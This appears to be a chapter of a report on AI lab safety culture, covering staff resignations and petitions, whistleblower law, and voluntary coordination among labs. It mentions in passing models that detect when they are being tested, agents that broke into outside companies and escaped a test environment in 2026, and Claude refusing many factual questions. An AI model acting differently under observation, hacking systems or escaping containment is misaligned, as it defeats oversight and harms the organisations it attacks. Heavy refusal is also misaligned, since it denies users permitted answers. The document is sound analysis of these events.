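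Hirschman started from the case of Nigeria's state railway, which kept giving poor service although it was losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway no longer heard their complaints, and public money replaced the lost income. An AI lab could decline in the same way if its most cautious staff left first while investors kept funding it.

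### How careful people come to accept more risk

Staff will not complain or leave unless they notice something is wrong. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explained how competent engineers can gradually stop noticing. The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints, but it did on the second flight, in November 1981. The engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and noted that a second ring sat behind the first. They judged the risk acceptable and wrote it up as procedure required.

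That judgement became the starting point for the next one. When later flights came back with similar damage, the engineers had already accepted it. When the damage was worse, they analysed it again and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers supported each small step with calculations, and nobody had to break a rule or hide anything.

In January 1986, unusually cold weather was forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers challenged the data, and the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. After a private discussion, the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven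 people on board died. In effect, NASA had asked the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, whereas in earlier reviews they had been asked to prove that a launch was safe.

AI researchers also get used to odd results. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that models knowing when someone is testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers who joined in 2026 have never worked with a frontier model that behaved otherwise, so they may feel less need to stop and understand this behaviour than someone who first saw it a few years ago. Rapid hiring may therefore speed up normalisation, although newcomers can also be the ones who ask why their colleagues aren't concerned.

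### Speaking up inside the lab

Another reporting channel would not have helped much at NASA, because the engineers had already reported the damage through the proper channels. Anthropic's channel for reporting policy breaches has a similar gap. It works better for an engineer who finds that a test was skipped than for one who thinks a test that every model passes is no longer informative.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of an employee's attempt to change a lab's decision. In early 2026 Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, campaigned against a contract that would let the American military use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose. By his account, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart to his post in an internal discussion channel. He approached them privately and, with some friends, gathered about 250 signatures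 for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also sent a 25-page proposal with draft contract terms to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Google signed the contract, although senior managers had insisted it would not, and Turner left.

This is one man's account, and the dispute was about military use rather than a dangerous model. Still, a lab can let staff object freely if it does not have to act on what they say. Nobody seems to have silenced Turner, and he reached some of the most senior people in the company, but by his account none of them stopped the deal.

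### What staff may say outside

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork let it cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning it existed. After Vox revealed the terms that month, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the promise.

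Such terms make resignations hard for outsiders to interpret. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, announced in 2024 that he had left but did not explain why. *OpenAI exodus* records that he answered "no comment" when asked. Readers could not tell whether he was free to say more. He later compared OpenAI to the Titanic, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*.

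Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that, by his account, made up about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal helped make the terms public, and it may be the clearest case of one departure changing a lab's rules.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed. The Hill reported that they objected to relying on ordinary whistleblower law because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them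 were "not yet regulated". OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants some of the letter's requests. It forbids frontier developers from punishing or gagging certain employees who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

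However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Coxon trained models and announced his worries on X, so this part of the law would probably not have protected him. Other Californian law protects any employee who reports a crime, but it isn't a crime to race towards superintelligence.

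Federal legislation could override state rules like these. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, that a bill the company drafted for Congress would leave whistleblower law to the states. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that the city council is considering a stronger incentive, which would give whistleblowers a share of any fine that results from their reports. This incentive would help only where a lab has broken an enforceable rule.

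### What the people who resigned alleged

Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, made the best-known charge against a lab's culture. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time. He also complained that his team lacked computing power, a claim specific enough for journalists to follow up. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

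Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to manage superintelligent systems responsibly. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on its readiness for AGI, left that October, and OpenAI dissolved his team, as it had Leike's. He wrote that he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. By 2026 he was publishing proposals for auditing the labs.

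Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a two-page letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. According to Tech Brew (2026), his concerns extended to crises beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. The letter attracted plenty of attention, but it named no decision that Anthropic could defend or reverse, and there is no sign that the company changed anything because of it. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over a specific decision to introduce advertising in ChatGPT.

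Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 had a much larger effect. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X. He thought staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he did not call the labs' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure on it and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His criticism was about where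 the race would lead, which no internal document could settle.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so money does not explain much. Anthropic asks some candidates in its culture interview how they would feel about losing their stock, and Coxon actually gave his up. If the interview was meant to find people like him, it worked.

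The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also stressed that today's models pose relatively little risk, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees are more concerned, though neither he nor Hubinger announced that he was leaving.

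It counts in Anthropic's favour that senior staff felt able to say this in public. But it is odd that Hubinger continues the work while thinking the risk is enormous. His reason is that a careful company at the frontier is better than none. Vaughan's engineers, by contrast, continued because they had persuaded themselves that the risk was small. More testing might have changed their minds about the seals, but it would do little to change Hubinger's, because his argument depends on what rivals are doing.

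Within days, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had resigned too, and the coverage linked their resignations to Coxon's. But according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*, Engels had left three weeks before his announcement, so he had probably gone before Coxon posted anything. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. In October he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted labs to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

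### Whether departures help or harm

Hirschman's railway example suggests that each of these resignations made the lab a little less cautious. Evidence from OpenAI in 2024 is consistent with this. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had reduced the staff working on AGI safety from about 30 people to about 16. One departure can also lead to another. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reports that the safety researcher Rosie Campbell left OpenAI because Brundage, a close colleague, had left and the company had closed his team.

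The 14 people who left were nearly half of a specialist group, though only a tiny share of a lab with thousands of employees. Losing that many specialists may remove the only people who know enough to object.

Many of the staff who resigned stayed in the industry. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which left OpenAI with fewer cautious staff and Anthropic with more. Whether that is good depends on which lab is likely to build the most dangerous model. If every lab's model could cause a disaster, having all the cautious people at one lab may be worse than having some at each.

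The opposite claim is that people who leave create outside pressure that they could never have created as staff. Coxon's case supports this best. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, and *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a broader reaction than the one to earlier warnings from lab staff. In October, Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testified to New York's city council. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also appeared, after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them.

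It is harder to find a decision that Coxon changed. Republican leaders in Congress showed no urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after the post, but the legislature had already passed it. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules that same day, after a summer in which its agents had gone rogue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that several labs' chief executives then called for a slowdown, which drew more attention to the subject. Because so much happened at once, nobody can say how much of the pressure came from Coxon's resignation.

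Coxon may have been heard more than Leike or Kokotajlo because he spoke soon after models had broken into real companies, and because people still at Anthropic confirmed what he said. His rank and the precision of his charges probably don't explain it, since Leike was far more senior and Kokotajlo more specific. A company can dismiss a former employee as bitter or badly informed, but that is much harder when its own head of alignment science agrees with him. If this explanation is right, a resignation has the most effect when some of the people who share the worry stay at the company.

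When a cautious employee resigns publicly, the lab loses that person immediately, while any outside pressure is uncertain but can affect every lab. Resigning publicly may well be worthwhile for a junior engineer whose absence would change no decision. Someone who helps decide whether to release a model gives up much more influence by leaving, and should probably have a specific allegation that outsiders can check.

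### Petitions and open letters

Employees can also act together, and the most powerful staff petition at a frontier lab supported a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

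The staff had reasons besides safety to want him back. A share sale that would have made many of them rich was in doubt, and some may have signed because everyone around them was signing. The board had hardly explained its decision, so staff could not judge whether it was right. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The employees showed that a board with full legal authority could not remove a chief executive whom the workforce wanted to keep, though it would be unfair to say that they voted against caution. Anthropic's trustees, who elect most of its board, could face the same resistance from a staff selected for its belief in the founders' mission.

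"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asks the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories want these tools because they see a real risk that AI research done by AI will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The statement does not ask any lab to slow down now.

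On the first day, 1,134 people signed. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Leike, Hubinger, Coxon, Chughtai and Engels, as well as Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

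The AI researcher Andrew Trask used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Mowshowitz found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. The ranking fits the idea that Anthropic selects for worry about AI, but its employees were also following their own boss, and many people at every lab may not have seen the statement yet. On the first day, 267 people, almost a quarter of those who signed, did so anonymously. Some perhaps value their privacy, but others may not have trusted their employer to take it well.

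Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Signing therefore took more courage at Meta, where it meant contradicting the chief executive, than at Anthropic.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the labs' leaders could "just stop". That is a fair challenge to Dario Amodei, who can delay a training run, but less fair to an engineer who can't. Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out newcomers, or asked why China would wait. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, found the wording too soft. He noted that "emerging risks" could refer to either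 today's security incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. But the vagueness also means that the signatories haven't agreed on when anyone should slow down, or by how much.

### When staff have bargaining power

Google's employees have campaigned against military contracts several times. In 2018 they protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew the contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with the campaign Turner took part in, which had the opposite result. The table lists both campaigns with the other two petitions.

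| Petition | Signatures | Pressure behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Thousands | Several resignations | Google let the contract lapse |
| Reinstating Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | A threat to move to Microsoft together | Altman returned and most of the board left |
| Pentagon contract, Google, 2026 | About 600, later about 1,000 | At least one resignation, after the signing | Google kept the contract |
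| "Pacing the Frontier", several labs, 2026 | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | No threat | Two labs endorsed it |

Since 2018, layoffs had made workers across the industry easier to frighten, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists its workers had used to organise. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only doing what its rivals did. The victory of 2018 was also temporary. Google promised after Maven not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025.

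OpenAI's staff and customers had more success opposing a similar Pentagon deal in 2026. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The customers probably helped a lot, since a boycott costs a company money even if no engineers leave.

Before his own campaign failed, Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it might care about losing ten people it could not replace, or even one. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff demand a delay that would cost a lab $500 million. If 100 engineers threaten to leave, each with a 10% chance of going and each departure costing $20 million, the lab's expected loss from refusing is $200 million, so it will refuse. If ten leading researchers make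 the same threat, each with a 30% chance of going and each departure costing $200 million, the expected loss is $600 million and the delay is cheaper.

A threat to resign has to come before the decision, and from people willing to carry it out. Jeff Dean, the only person Turner thought might be enough on his own, had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. He signed a court brief backing Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. He left Google in August 2026, months after it had signed the contract. Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to it.

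### If AI does more of the research

A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) that automation was already making internal pushback harder because it means the industry needs fewer people. A walkout does little damage if AI agents keep working, and Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's models were writing most of the code that went into the company's software by June 2026.

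For a while, though, automation could make the remaining people more powerful. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the space shuttle Challenger's seals, describes work in which one bad step ruins the rest, so the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each step. In a project with ten steps, each done at 90% quality, losing a key person might cut their step to 50%. The other nine steps multiply to 0.39, so the quality of the result would fall by 0.39 × 0.4, or about 0.15. If AI raises those nine steps to 99%, they multiply to 0.91, and losing the same person lowers quality by about 0.37, more than twice as much. The person's power disappears only when AI can do the tenth step as well.

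Staff bargaining power may become concentrated in a shrinking group before it disappears. The junior staff who run the tests would lose theirs early. Those who kept it would mostly be senior researchers with a lot of stock, who might use it as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Staff who want a rule protecting dissent, or a say in when a lab must stop, would do better to demand it while the lab still needs many of them.

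Automation also reduces the number of staff who could report a problem. If a lab that once needed 50 people to train a model now needs only five, 45 fewer people could notice a skipped test and tell somebody.

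## How rival labs coordinate without a binding agreement

A lab's own staff and rules can restrain only that lab, and if it slows down alone, it may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Labs have therefore tried informal alliances, meaning coordination that no court or regulator can enforce. They can copy one another's safety practices, share information about dangers, test one another's models, promise to meet common standards or slow down together. Labs have made the least progress on slowing down together, which requires far more trust than copying a good practice. A lab loses little if its rivals later drop a practice it copied, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it slows down and the others carry on.

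### Copying a rival's safety practices

Labs can copy one another without talking. The best-known case is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Amodei credits recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, with spreading good practices, but the dates when companies published their safety frameworks suggest that governments did more to spread those. Britain had requested safety policies for its 2023 summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit opened in Seoul. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the first two weeks of that month, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs and xAI published a draft. Companies that only wanted to match a rival or please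 recruits would have had no reason to publish in the same two weeks.

Imitation probably explains what the frameworks contain, though. Most link safeguards to levels of capability, as METR had proposed and Anthropic had done first. A company that has to write a framework from scratch by a deadline will naturally look at what its rivals have written.

The labs also adopted an exception to their safeguards for cases where rivals are careless, though nobody at the summits had asked for one. Anthropic added its footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their own versions within six months. Exceptions can spread as easily as safeguards, and apparently faster, even though the labs may have thought of this one independently because they all face the same competition.

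If a lab drops a practice that others have copied, the others can keep it, but the first lab's example becomes less persuasive. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to halt, no other lab could hold it to the promise, and any executive elsewhere who wanted a looser policy gained a respectable precedent.

### Sharing information about dangers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would create or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. ExecutiveBiz's *Chris Meserole Named Frontier Model Forum Executive Director* lists the Forum's aims as advancing safety research, sharing knowledge with academics and policymakers, and working out best practices. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies, which did not include xAI, had signed an agreement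 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

An example with invented figures shows why a lab would want to take part. Suppose criminals have found a way to trick models into helping with weapons, and each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of noticing it in a given month. If the labs share everything, the chance that they all learn of it that month is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A lab that leaves the group has only its own 20% chance, while the remaining four still have a 59% chance. The lab that leaves therefore loses much more than the others do.

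But a lab can stay in the group and keep quiet about what it finds. It still has a 67% chance of learning about the trick, while the other labs' chance drops to 59% and they can't tell why. A lab could be tempted to do this when the flaw is in its own model and reporting it would be embarrassing.

Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Members share the most sensitive information in private, with good reason, because publishing a dangerous trick helps people use it. The break-ins of 2026 raise some doubt, however. Google didn't disclose until September that Gemini had broken into other companies in May, and nothing public shows whether it knew at the time or warned the other members. If it did both, they could have checked their own tests well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

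### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Both relaxed some of their usual safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were more willing to help simulated users with misuse such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while o3 and another OpenAI model refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Whether refusing more or answering more is safer depends on how people use the answers.

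A rival has some advantages as a tester. Its staff know how these models fail, have built different tests, and gain nothing by being lenient. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither could have stopped a bad release. Letting a competitor examine an unfinished model would be a bigger concession, because the competitor would learn what was coming and roughly how good it was.

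Anthropic and OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and either could have ended it by withdrawing access. On 1 August 2025, before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The distinction was sensible, but it meant that OpenAI's ability to test Claude depended on Anthropic's goodwill during a dispute between the two companies.

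### Promising to meet common standards

Labs can also make the same promises, usually to a government. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have both staff and outsiders test models for dangers before release, to report what their models could and could not do, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

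In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

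A zero here means that a company had shown no evidence of security, though it may still have had some. Firms have decent reasons not to describe their security measures in public, but the public can't rely much on a promise it has no way to check. The researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet such commitments in a form that others can verify. A high disclosure score is also weak evidence that a company will avoid accidents, since OpenAI scored highest and its agents broke out of a test environment a year later.

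The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and refrain from developing or releasing any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu), neither of which had made the White House commitments.

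METR's comparison at the end of 2025 included frameworks from ten of those 16 companies. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Z.ai were among the six not included. Some companies that published frameworks left out the hardest promise, which was to halt development under certain conditions. xAI, for example, set no such conditions. Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt, which is hard to reconcile with what it had agreed to in Seoul unless it expects always to find adequate safeguards in time.

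Breaking the Seoul promises has brought companies some bad publicity but no penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety report until several weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter accusing the company of violating its commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no one had the authority to rule on whether it was.

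### The White House Accord and the Paris call

After the break-ins of 2026, President Trump asked the companies for promises too. The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five American labs and Nvidia signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI.) Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack anything.
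2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The first layer improves on a standard that applies only at release, because the break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models. The third layer is weaker than it sounds. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The accord also doesn't choose a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points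 out. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards, and until they do, the six audits could each apply a different one.

The board committee may matter most, because it is the only layer above the chief executive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have helped if the same executives could ignore it, whereas a board committee could overrule them, provided somebody told it about the warnings.

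Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Others at the meeting did not sign, including, according to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, although both companies develop their own large models.

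Two months later, the companies agreed to some deadlines for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting on 3 December at which they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

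Deadlines make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Anthropic already has METR's staff in its offices, so it may have to change little. If xAI keeps its promises, the accord could make more difference there, as xAI got an F for governance in the Future of Life Institute's index.

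In November, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed a second pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. They agreed to permit some independent testing, disclose risks, follow common technical standards, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The promise to shut down systems is stronger than anything in the White House accord, but the public description does not specify who would decide when a problem is serious enough to require it.

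| Pledge | Companies | Notable absentees | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | xAI | None built in |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including xAI and Z.ai | DeepSeek | Public frameworks, due by February 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon | An auditor for each company and a committee of its own board |
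| Paris call, November 2026 | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere | Google, Meta | Not yet clear |

The American and Chinese governments have not signed the Paris call either. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the table that made all four pledges, and they were already among the more open to outside scrutiny. Pledges like these tend to attract the companies that need them least. Meta and xAI did sign the White House accord, perhaps because Trump was present or because it required less of them.

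A company that abandoned any of these pledges would face criticism and perhaps a call from a government minister. The other signatories could still keep theirs, because a safety audit at Google works just as well if xAI cancels its own. But they would be paying for checks that a competitor had dropped, and might start to question whether to continue them.

### A standards body funded by the labs

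In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test advanced models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. Scripps News reports that industry would pay for it, the government would oversee it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would staff it. Hassabis argued that it would need substantial funding to attract excellent researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

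Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was reportedly considering an agency like FINRA that would report to the stock market regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against it in a phone call. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

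Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI later confirmed that it was working with the other two. The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and dropped government oversight from the plan. It would be a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry funds to set and check rules for its own members.

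The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have made. The last of these could be the most useful, because companies have interpreted the Seoul commitments so differently. The planners had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some, and members of the working group worried that it lacked the resources to keep up.

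The working group discussed several possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached some of these people. Barnes knows the subject as well as anyone, but she could have a conflict of interest, because the Authority would certify auditors and METR might seek certification.

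The Authority does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the companies hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027. An aggregator claimed in October that it was already running, but none of the three companies appears to have announced this. CNA's account of the December meeting on the White House accord reports that each company is to hire its own auditor and does not mention the Authority.

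The companies have also not set out how the Authority would enforce its rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The comparison with FINRA fails here because a brokerage that deals with the public in the United States has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of business. An AI lab that disliked a ruling could resign from the Authority and keep selling its models. The remaining members would still share tests and reporting rules, but these would no longer cover the lab they probably most wanted to monitor.

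Some companies fear the opposite problem, an Authority with too much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere signed the Paris call, which suggests that he does support guardrails.

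His objection has some force. If big customers came to insist on certified models, three of the richest developers would in effect have set the entry requirements for everyone else. The planners do not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, which reduces the burden on smaller firms but also leaves out a lab that has had its own break-in. (Competition law may limit what the three can agree on anyway.)

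### Slowing down together

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

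OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause, and it is hard to imagine when it would. Its leaders would have to conclude that a competitor was ahead, was close to AGI and had sound values, and they could avoid the obligation by disputing any of the three. Fundraising has made the promise harder to keep. Basu writes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and people who invest on those terms expect it to compete. If OpenAI ignored the clause, the other project would still face a rival, as it does now.

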